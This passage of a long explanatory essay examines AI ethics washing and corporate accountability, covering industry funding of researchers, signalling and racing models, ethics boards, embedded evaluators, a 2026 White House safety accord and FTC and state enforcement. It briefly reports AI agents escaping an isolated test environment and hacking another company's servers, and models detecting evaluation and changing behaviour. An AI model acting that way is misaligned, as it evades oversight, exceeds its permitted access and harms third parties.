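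Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, measured how common such money is. They searched the CVs and websites of computer science research faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted grants and awards to a faculty member as direct funding, and used a wider category that also included support during graduate study and any past job, even an internship.

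| Faculty members | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages leave out everyone whose history was unclear. Of the 49 people who had published on AI ethics, 16 did not give enough information about direct funding. The share of the 49 with direct funding could therefore be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 had any, to 71%, if all of them did.

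People who wrote about ethics were also no more likely to have direct funding than AI researchers in general, so the figures do not show that companies were singling out ethicists. But a university looking for an AI ethicist without industry ties would have had trouble finding one in these four departments. The data end in April 2020 and cover only elite universities.

Abdalla and Abdalla found similar ties in journals and at a conference. Ten of 17 opinion pieces on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a past or present financial link to the companies. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at the NeurIPS conference had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for one of them. The exception was a workshop on finance, which had four heads of AI from large banks.

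They compare this with the tobacco industry, which paid for thousands of scientific papers through a research council. Much of that research was sound, but most of the money went to subjects other than the effects of smoking on health. The industry could therefore appear to support science while researchers studied other questions. A sponsor can influence a field this way without asking anyone to falsify a result. In AI, the equivalent would be a field with many papers on measuring bias in facial recognition and few on whether the police should use it.

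Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge an important gap in their comparison and make no claim about intent. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their intentions, but no comparable set of documents exists for technology companies. The study also did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, which would be the most direct test of Lütge's standard.

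There is some evidence that companies put pressure on the researchers they employ. Green cites reports that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" when writing about sensitive topics. University researchers who write papers with Google's staff may feel some of the same pressure.

### What OpenAI talks about

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, found that OpenAI rarely mentioned ethics, although one might expect a company using ethics as decoration to mention it often. They counted words related to ethics in 424 articles from the company's website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They also examined 30 research publications that used the word "ethics" or a variant of it.

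Only 16 of the 424 OpenAI web articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a variant of it, and 11 of those did so just once. The article with the most uses announced the appointment of a chief compliance officer and used the word in giving his previous job title at Uber. In 2024, "ethics" and its variants appeared seven times on the site, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. The team found mentions of ethics in a larger share of OpenAI's research papers, 31 of the 180 it checked (17%). Two of the three papers that mentioned it most had co-authors from outside the company.

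The data that Wilfley and colleagues collected do not support their conclusion that they have identified significant ethics washing. They counted words without comparing them with OpenAI's actions, so they cannot show a gap between what the company said and what it did. A company could treat its users fairly without ever writing "ethics", and many articles about safety concern harm to people, which is an ethical subject. The totals are also raw counts, so they would rise if OpenAI published more. The meaning of a word can change too. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule by which a program chooses its actions.

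The study better supports its other claim, that OpenAI mostly discusses its responsibilities in terms of safety and risk. This wording may affect whom the company consults. Engineers seem like the right people to consult about a safety problem, but a question of justice might also require consulting the people who stand to lose their jobs.

### What the accusation can get wrong

Some critics respond to ethics washing by attacking ethics itself. Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer, joked in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, calls this "ethics bashing" in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). In a longer version for the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Bietti argues that these critics confuse moral reasoning with the company committees that call their work ethics, and then reject both, even though their own complaint that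 companies behave badly is a moral one.

Bietti uses surveillance to show what people would lose by refusing to discuss ethics. Surveillance is open to at least three objections: people who feel watched censor themselves, companies or officials may use the data to discriminate, and secret monitoring fails to treat people with equal respect. These objections support different laws. Someone who cares only about discrimination might accept surveillance with strong safeguards, while someone who cares about respect might want to ban it. A legislature that refuses to discuss ethics still has to choose between these laws, and will probably choose with less thought.

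This answers Alston's joke well but is a weaker reply to Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official whom Bietti also criticises. Nemitz asked which problems society could safely leave to ethics and which needed enforceable, democratically made laws. Bietti answers that law always rests on moral judgements, but Nemitz could accept this and still ask who will stop a company that makes bad ones.

Bietti argues that moral reasoning itself shows what is wrong with most corporate ethics programmes, because a company that pays for ethical advice can keep it within limits that suit the business. Facebook, for example, set up an Oversight Board of outside experts to rule on disputed posts. Bietti accepts that the board may do some good, but argues that it draws attention away from the algorithms that decide which posts people see. She also thinks that ethical work loses value when a company does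 it for profit or reputation. A user whose post the board restores has little reason to care about Facebook's motives, but those motives help predict whether Facebook will keep the board if it becomes expensive.

Defenders of public promises argue that even an insincere promise gives critics something to cite. Microsoft said in 2018 that it would not deploy facial recognition where it might endanger democratic freedoms. The next year it invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose technology was in use at checkpoints in the West Bank. Green treats the investment as a sign that corporate ethics is worth little.

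But campaigners and journalists judged the investment by Microsoft's own principles, and the company hired a former US attorney general, Eric Holder, to investigate. His team confirmed that the technology was used at checkpoints but did not find that it powered mass surveillance in the West Bank. In 2020 Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in facial recognition companies. Public anger might have had the same effect without the principles. Still, the investigators could apply a standard that Microsoft had set for itself and could hardly reject.

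### When a pledge is informative

Economists can use signalling theory to work out when a pledge gives outsiders evidence about the company that makes it. Michael Spence developed the theory in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful from it. If able students find a degree easier to get, having one is evidence of ability.

Suppose that signing an ethics pledge brings any firm a benefit worth 10, through customers, recruits and goodwill. Signing costs an insincere firm 15 but a sincere firm only 4, because the sincere firm already does most of what the pledge requires. The sincere firm gains 6 by signing and the insincere one would lose 5, so only the sincere firm signs, and others can tell from the signature that it is sincere.

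If signing is free, both firms gain 10 by signing, so both sign. Someone who thought beforehand that half of all firms were sincere should still think so afterwards.

A pledge separates sincere firms from insincere ones only if the benefit of signing is larger than the cost to a sincere firm and smaller than the cost to an insincere one. A high cost alone is not enough. With a benefit of 10, no firm would sign if signing cost every firm 12, and all would sign if it cost every firm 4. Making a pledge more prestigious can therefore make it uninformative. If the benefit rose to 20, the insincere firm, whose cost is 15, would gain 5 by signing, so both kinds of firm would sign.

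An insincere firm may face a higher cost because it might be exposed. Suppose it spends nothing on keeping the pledge but loses 30 if exposed. With a 50% chance of exposure, its expected cost is 15, as in the example. If the chance falls to 20%, the expected cost is 6, and the firm signs.

Wagner's proposals for telling serious ethics frameworks from empty ones make sense in these terms. He wants companies to involve outsiders early and regularly, allow independent oversight, explain how they make decisions and justify their choice of standards. He also wants them to say what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law, and never to use ethics as a substitute for human rights. Independent oversight fits the example best because a firm that already behaves well has much less to fear from an inspector.

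Signalling theory also raises a problem for the critics' argument about regulation. If publishing an ethics text is easy and every company does it, well-informed lawmakers and customers should give no credit for it, and companies should gain little. Ethics washing works best on people who don't notice how easy the promise was to make. Companies may also sign easy pledges without expecting any praise, because refusing looks suspicious once nearly everyone else has signed.

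### Pledges with a punishment attached

A pledge can also change what firms do, particularly when each would be careful if it could trust its rival to do the same. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a mathematical model of two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins the prize, and they share it if they tie. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

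Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 50% risk of disaster. If we ignore the small income earned during the race, the model gives the payoffs below, where the whole prize is worth 1, or 1.5 if it is won 1.5 times as fast.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.75 | 0.375 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, each earns 0.375, less than the 0.5 each would earn if both were safe.

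This conflict arises only at intermediate levels of risk. If *s* is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here. Below that, the best result for everyone in the model is to skip precautions. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%, a developer that doesn't know what its rival will do is better off being safe, so no one has to intervene.

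That creates a problem for a regulator who does not know the risk. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), by the same four researchers, had tested punishment for all unsafe behaviour. Such punishment could reduce risky behaviour even in the low-risk races where that behaviour is beneficial in the model.

In the newer model, developers can instead offer to commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that breaks its commitment faces punishment. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. When the risk is low, most refuse to commit and openly take risks. At intermediate levels, the most successful strategy at first is to commit, punish those that break their commitment, and skip precautions when racing a rival that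 refuses to commit. When the risk is high, most developers act safely without any agreement.

Commitments help because a developer that refuses to commit can no longer take advantage of a careful rival. The rival will not be careful without an agreement. In the table, each developer gets 0.375 without an agreement and 0.5 if both commit and keep their word.

Without punishment, however, a developer could do even better by committing and then cheating, for a payoff of 0.75. In the model, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, but it also slows the honest developer that imposes it. If the honest developer slows by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, it stays ahead. If it slows by 1, it stops and the cheat wins at a speed of 0.5. Cheats do appear in the simulations when punishing slows the honest developer this much. Han and colleagues also had an outside institution impose the punishment, so that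 the honest developer lost no speed, and got similar results.

In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so the claim that recklessness can be best for everyone leaves out harm to customers and bystanders. This is a serious omission for risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons, which could harm many people outside the company. The results also come from equations and simulations, with no data on real companies.

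The commitments are voluntary only in that developers can refuse them. The model penalizes developers who join and then cheat, which few real AI ethics frameworks do. In the model, a developer can also see whether its rival took precautions in the previous round. Real companies test their AI systems in private, so a company may never learn that a competitor skipped a test.

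## What accountability requires

Even if a skipped test came to light, the company might not have to explain it to anyone. Accountability begins when the company must explain what it did. In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published the best-known definition, which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court, a board of directors or a professional council.

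The obligation can be informal. A public official may feel bound to answer reporters after an accident, though no law requires it. The consequences only have to be possible. A minister who faces no consequences after an inquiry was still accountable to it, because it could have led to a resignation.

People also use "accountable" to praise anyone who behaves decently, but Bovens distinguished that usage from his own. By his definition, a company can behave well for years without being accountable to anybody. Being accountable also doesn't stop a company from behaving badly before its forum finds out.

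### Responsibility, transparency and auditing

A company can be responsible for something without being accountable for it. When six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, President Trump's adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Accepting responsibility takes only a statement, but the companies become accountable once somebody else can ask what they did about safety and impose consequences if the answer is poor.

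Transparency means letting outsiders see information. Suppose a bank sends rejected loan applicants letters explaining its reasons, and publishes the number of letters it sends each month. A reader who notices that the number has halved can ask why, but the bank doesn't have to reply.

An audit compares conduct with a standard. An auditor might find that some of the bank's letters give no reasons. If the report goes to a manager who can ignore it, the bank has been audited but has not had to answer to anyone.

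### A minimum test

Bovens's definition covers weak forums as well as strong ones. A company could meet it by choosing a junior employee as its forum, answering a few questions and accepting a mild rebuke. A framework meant to make a company keep its commitments has to pass a stricter test with four conditions.

The company must not be able to rewrite the standard alone, as xAI did when it dropped thresholds that its own model had exceeded.

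The forum also needs information it can check. If all its evidence comes from a summary the company wrote, it can judge only the summary.

Independence means the people who judge the company do not need its goodwill to keep their jobs, funding or access. Independence is a matter of degree, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for developers, used to work for them, or hope to study their systems.

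Finally, an unfavourable judgement must have a consequence for the company, which could otherwise treat it as an opinion and carry on exactly as before. The consequence could be a fine, but a delayed release or the public resignation of a respected adviser can also hurt the company.

Several bodies can meet the four conditions between them. For example, an evaluator can supply the information and a board can act on it, provided the findings reach the board.

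Outsiders also need to know the standard to judge the forum. The White House drew up a review framework for AI in August 2026 but did not publish it. Officials could use such a framework to question developers closely or to approve everything without scrutiny, and the public would have no way to tell which.

### Ethics boards

Companies have often tried to answer critics by appointing outside advisers. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. The members included Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who had served on the European expert group, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions.

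More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James's appointment because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

The council would have failed the minimum test even if it had survived, because Google wrote the principles, chose the members, would have decided what to show them, and could have ignored their advice. Employees had no formal role, but they imposed a consequence within nine days.

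Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, gave its ethics board more to do. The company set up the board in 2018 and told members about products before announcing them. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed.

In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. The members voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Within days nine of the board's twelve members resigned and Smith paused the project.

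Axon's board had good information and could speak publicly, so its members could embarrass the company, which Google's board never had the chance to do. But Smith was free to overrule their vote, and they could use their strongest form of pressure, resignation, only once. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the original board had advised against in 2019. The technology had improved since then, which may justify a different decision, but the members who gave that advice were no longer on a board where they could question the change.

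### Evaluators inside the company

An adviser who attends a few meetings a year sees what the company chooses to present, whereas evaluators who work inside the company can look for themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

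OpenAI followed a month later with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators' right to publish matters because it stops the company from deciding whether bad findings come out. Some power to redact is reasonable, since a report on a model's defences could help somebody get around them. But the company can also use that power to hide embarrassing findings, and readers can't check the reason for a redaction. It would help if evaluators could always publish the number of redactions and say whether any of them changed a conclusion.

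A right to request delays may matter more than it seems. If a developer releases a new model every few months, a report that arrives one release late describes a model customers no longer use.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work full-time inside a large bank. METR's staff have similar access but less authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices and fine it if it refuses. METR can publish a finding that a safeguard does not work, but Anthropic can leave the safeguard as it is. Evaluators also depend on the companies for access, so they have some reason to avoid a dispute that would prevent future evaluations. This does not show that METR has softened its findings, and an organisation that depends on its reputation for candour has a strong reason not to.

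### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short text at the White House. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

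The agreement followed a run of incidents in which models broke into outside systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases, as Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers want, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into computer systems they were not meant to enter.
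2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and whether the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

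The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, but committed to them either way.

Banks have long arranged their controls in similar layers. The design is useful because the staff who run a safeguard are not its only judges, and problems can reach the directors by two routes. However, the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). xAI may therefore have to do more to meet the accord than Anthropic, which had already published far more detailed commitments.

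"Operating as intended" is the weakest phrase in the text because the company decides what it intends. If its only control on hacking is a brief weekly check of a log, and someone does it every week, the auditor can truthfully report that the control is operating as intended. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, Wheeler (2026) similarly objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

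The regular meetings could fix this if the six companies used them to agree on what an adequate control looks like. No single company could then rewrite the standard, and auditors would have something to measure against. But the companies are competitors, and they might settle on a standard that all of them find easy to meet.

*Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that the pact names no auditor, so each company also finds its own. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's conclusions, so a damning report could go no further than the board committee.

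### How much can a board committee do?

The committee comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense. Directors can summon and question managers, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. But directors are supposed to look after the company, and the accord gives them no separate duty to the public. Some can also be removed by the person they oversee. Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls most of its shareholders' votes and can replace its directors.

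In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It was then the board of a non-profit whose mission was to benefit humanity, which gave its members an unusually free hand. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

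The directors explained themselves badly, and the staff may have been right to object. Still, the episode is a warning about the accord's fourth layer, because a committee with every formal power can lose as soon as it uses one if employees and investors oppose it.

### "Morally binding"

The White House announced no mechanism for enforcing its agreement with major AI developers, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

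The phrase makes sense because breaking a promise can be wrong even if nobody punishes it. But a moral obligation does not create a forum, so a person can owe a friend an apology for twenty years without anyone asking about it.

It is also unclear who could release the companies from the promise. A later agreement at the White House could cancel it if they made it to Trump, who signed alongside them, but no president could release them if they made it to the public, as their language about building trust with "customers and the public" suggests.

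Trump proposed something like a forum. Rugaber and colleagues report a plan for a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and for somebody to oversee the agreement. The administration's AI task force has since set deadlines for the four layers. A committee would meet much of the minimum test if it could read the auditors' reports, question the companies and publish its conclusions, but it would add very little if it could only confirm that each company has an auditor.

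Trump gave reporters a reason for leaving the policing to the companies: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." It is hard, but that is a reason to use specialists rather than rely on the companies. The accord itself requires an outside evaluator, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders access.

Critics mostly accepted the four steps but said they were not enough. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, went further, saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

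The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was friendlier. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including the freedom to invent better safety methods.

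One good argument for a voluntary accord is that nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, and a law passed in a hurry might have fixed a poor method in place for years. Under an accord, companies and evaluators can try several methods, and legislators can adopt whichever works. But this argument treats the accord as a trial period, which has to end. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the agreement a start, but Duball notes that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Without a date for deciding what comes next, a company can call its arrangements provisional for as long as it likes.

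### Comparing the arrangements

The table applies the minimum test to these arrangements. For comparison, the last row shows how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI.

| Arrangement | Standard the company cannot rewrite alone | Information the forum can check | Independence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council (2019) | No | What Google chose to show; it never met | Weak; Google picked the members and dissolved it | None |
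| Axon's ethics board (2018–22) | No | Good, including unannounced products | Moderate; outside experts whom Axon appointed | Public dissent and resignation |
| METR at Anthropic (2026) | No | Very good | Moderate; no veto, but Anthropic grants the access and can redact | Publication |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI (2026) | No | Good within an agreed scope | Moderate; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Publication |
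| Joint Commitment (2026) | Partly; the text is shared, but each company designs its controls | Outside auditor, with no duty to publish | Moderate on paper; depends on the auditor and directors | None stated |
| FDA device review | Yes | Yes, though weaker once a device is on sale | Strong | Recall or withdrawal from the market |

The voluntary arrangements have improved most in the information they give outsiders. METR's staff can see things at Anthropic that no outsider could have seen at Google in 2019. The arrangements have improved much less on standards, because a company that opens its files to an evaluator can still decide for itself what counts as safe enough.

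### Employees, reporters and reputation

Publication and resignation hurt a company only if somebody reacts to them. Bovens doubted that the general public could be a forum in the full sense, because it is not a definite body that an actor reports to and debates with, and it often has no power to impose anything. Employees and reporters are more definite groups than the general public.

Employees know what happens inside the company and can refuse to work on a project. Google gave up its Project Maven contract in 2018 after thousands of its staff protested, and dissolved its ethics council the next year after another staff protest. Employees' power depends on how badly the company needs them, so it is greatest for a few hundred sought-after researchers and small for the people who label data. Employees also have their own interests, and many own shares in the company. At OpenAI in 2023, they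 defeated the board that was supposed to supervise the business by threatening to quit together.

Companies can also make it costly for employees to speak out. Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the news site Vox reported on the agreements.

Reporters can question a company in front of a large audience, but they often learn of a problem only after it has caused harm. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report drew on company emails. Duball writes that executives had called for faster testing of a model and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks.

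In this case, the employees who raised concerns could not stop the work despite what they knew, and the newspaper that could publish the information got it months too late. OpenAI had no duty to explain itself to the employees or the newspaper. It had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the article appeared, but outsiders cannot tell whether the coming publicity influenced that decision.

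Reputation is also an unreliable penalty because the damage depends more on how much attention an incident gets than on how much the company was at fault. A careful company can be hurt by reporting a vivid incident, while a careless one that discloses nothing keeps its reputation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents, and both had to answer for them in the press. If the public punishes disclosure more than silence, other companies have a reason to keep quiet. An outside evaluator with a right to publish reduces this problem, because a company can no longer count on keeping incidents secret.

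Employees and the press can therefore sometimes act as a forum. They work best together, when an employee has evidence, a reporter will print it, and the company depends enough on somebody's approval to respond. Nobody can arrange these conditions in advance, whereas a board or a regulator has to meet even when there is no scandal.

### Voluntary commitments beside other kinds of oversight

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares voluntary commitments with five other arrangements. The paper, from April 2026, draws six conditions for legitimate authority from political theory:

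- legitimacy: the people bound by decisions get reasons they could reasonably accept
- accountability: Bovens's conditions work in practice, with an independent forum that has shown it can enforce its judgements
- corrigibility: outsiders can correct or stop an AI system
- non-domination: the people affected can contest decisions
- subsidiarity: decisions happen at the lowest level that can handle them
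- resilience: the arrangement can survive the failure of one part

Rost rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six conditions. The voluntary commitments, which include the White House and Seoul pledges and the frontier safety frameworks, fail on four, the worst result of any arrangement, and are strained on the other two, corrigibility and subsidiarity. The ratings for accountability are as follows.

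| Arrangement | Accountability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software such as COMPAS | Strained | Trade secrets block scrutiny, and no body has to investigate errors |
| FDA review of AI medical devices | Strong | Public evidence, advisory committees and the power to recall devices |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Heavy reliance on self-assessment; many national authorities not yet in place |
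| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections | Strong | Physical checks, a governing board and possible United Nations sanctions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate | Published evaluations and scrutiny by Parliament |
| Voluntary commitments by AI developers | Failing | Self-reporting, with no forum and no consequences |

Rost's rating of the British institute seems too high at first because it depends mostly on how well the institute answers to Parliament and the public, whereas the FDA's rating depends on how well manufacturers answer to the agency. AI companies do not have to answer to the institute. They can refuse to give it a model before release, and nobody has to report the refusal.

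Rost is also more lenient towards the companies on corrigibility than the paper's definition allows. Under that definition, outsiders must have the authority to correct or halt a system. Rost rates the British institute as failing because it has no such authority, but rates the voluntary commitments as only "strained" because companies can correct themselves. Rost concedes that a reviewer might prefer "failing", which is the rating the definition supports. The commitments would then fail on five of the six conditions.

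Rost may judge accountability slightly too harshly. Rost concludes that none of Bovens's conditions was met, but companies had already published a good deal about their tests, and outsiders had used this information to criticise the companies. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI made later in 2026 improve the information further, but they do not change Rost's other findings, that no forum can demand a justification and no body can impose a consequence.

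Rost made all 36 ratings alone and presents the results as hypotheses. The sample also cannot show whether voluntary commitments do so badly because they cover the most capable systems, which are the hardest to oversee, or because they are the weakest by design.

The comparison with nuclear inspectors raises a problem that no redesign of ethics boards would solve. An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges and test dust for traces of uranium. An AI evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also detect that they are being evaluated, with up to 80% accuracy in research that Rost cites, and change their behaviour. Even if a company opened every file to an honest evaluator, both could still be wrong about what the model would do in use.

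The FDA deals with uncertainty by requiring manufacturers to produce evidence that a device is safe and effective before they can sell it. Rost finds the agency's oversight weaker where it relies on manufacturers to report problems after a sale. An AI developer that has made only voluntary commitments can release a model while its evaluators are still unsure, and they have no power to delay the release.

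## How a voluntary text becomes enforceable

A text is enforceable when somebody has the power to make a company comply with it or to penalise a breach. Evaluators who cannot delay a release lack that power, however much they know. A voluntary text can become enforceable later, sometimes without any change to its wording, when a regulator, court, legislature or customer attaches consequences to it.

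| Route | What the company must do | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | Not mislead customers | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it; some states can fine at once |
| Duty to follow one's own framework | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Attorneys general of California and New York | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
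| Code tied to a law | Meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Principles rewritten as statute | Avoid banned uses and meet the requirements for high-risk systems | Mostly national authorities in the EU | Up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned uses |
| Contract | Keep its side of the agreement | The other party | Damages, a court order or lost business |
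| Negligence | Take reasonable care | Injured people, through the courts | Damages |

### A broken promise as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, can act against deceptive practices in almost any business. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

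Deception law covers commitments much better than principles. Suppose a hospital picks an AI supplier whose website says it tests every model for leaks of patient data. If the supplier runs no such tests, the statement meets both conditions. A supplier that only endorses the line "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design" has made no factual claim that the FTC could disprove.

The US ban on deceptive business practices can cover a company's claim to follow a voluntary code. In 2010 Google used its customers' Gmail contacts to start a social network called Buzz, although its privacy policy promised to ask before using information for a new purpose. The FTC charged the company with deception the following year, alleging in part that Google had falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor principles, a voluntary code for companies that moved personal data from Europe to the United States.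 Google did not have to adopt the code, but the FTC could bring this charge because Google had told the public that it followed the principles.

Google settled without paying a fine, but it accepted an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside audits for 20 years. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order, partly by telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies. The FTC can seldom fine a company for a first deception, so fines usually come only after a company breaks an order.

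A company may change its promises, but it can't always apply the change retroactively. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal details. It rented some out anyway, rewrote its policy to allow this, and applied the new policy to details it already held. The FTC objected to both the rentals and the retroactive change, and made the company give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. By that reasoning, Google probably deceived nobody when it dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, because it published the new principles openly and had not used the old ones to obtain anything from customers.

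The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is not an accusation, but it lets officials compare a company's published text with its internal records, which ordinary readers of a safety framework cannot see.

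State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and some have gone to court. The Florida Attorney General alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT to the public. The suit, filed on 1 June 2026, also names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

California's case bears more directly on safety promises. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. He also alleges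 that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and broke its internal policies.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack.

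The reply about other labs may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception, because a company can mislead people about a problem its competitors share. The outcome may depend on how specific OpenAI's assurances were. A court can check a claim of constant oversight against the logs, but getting them may take a while. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

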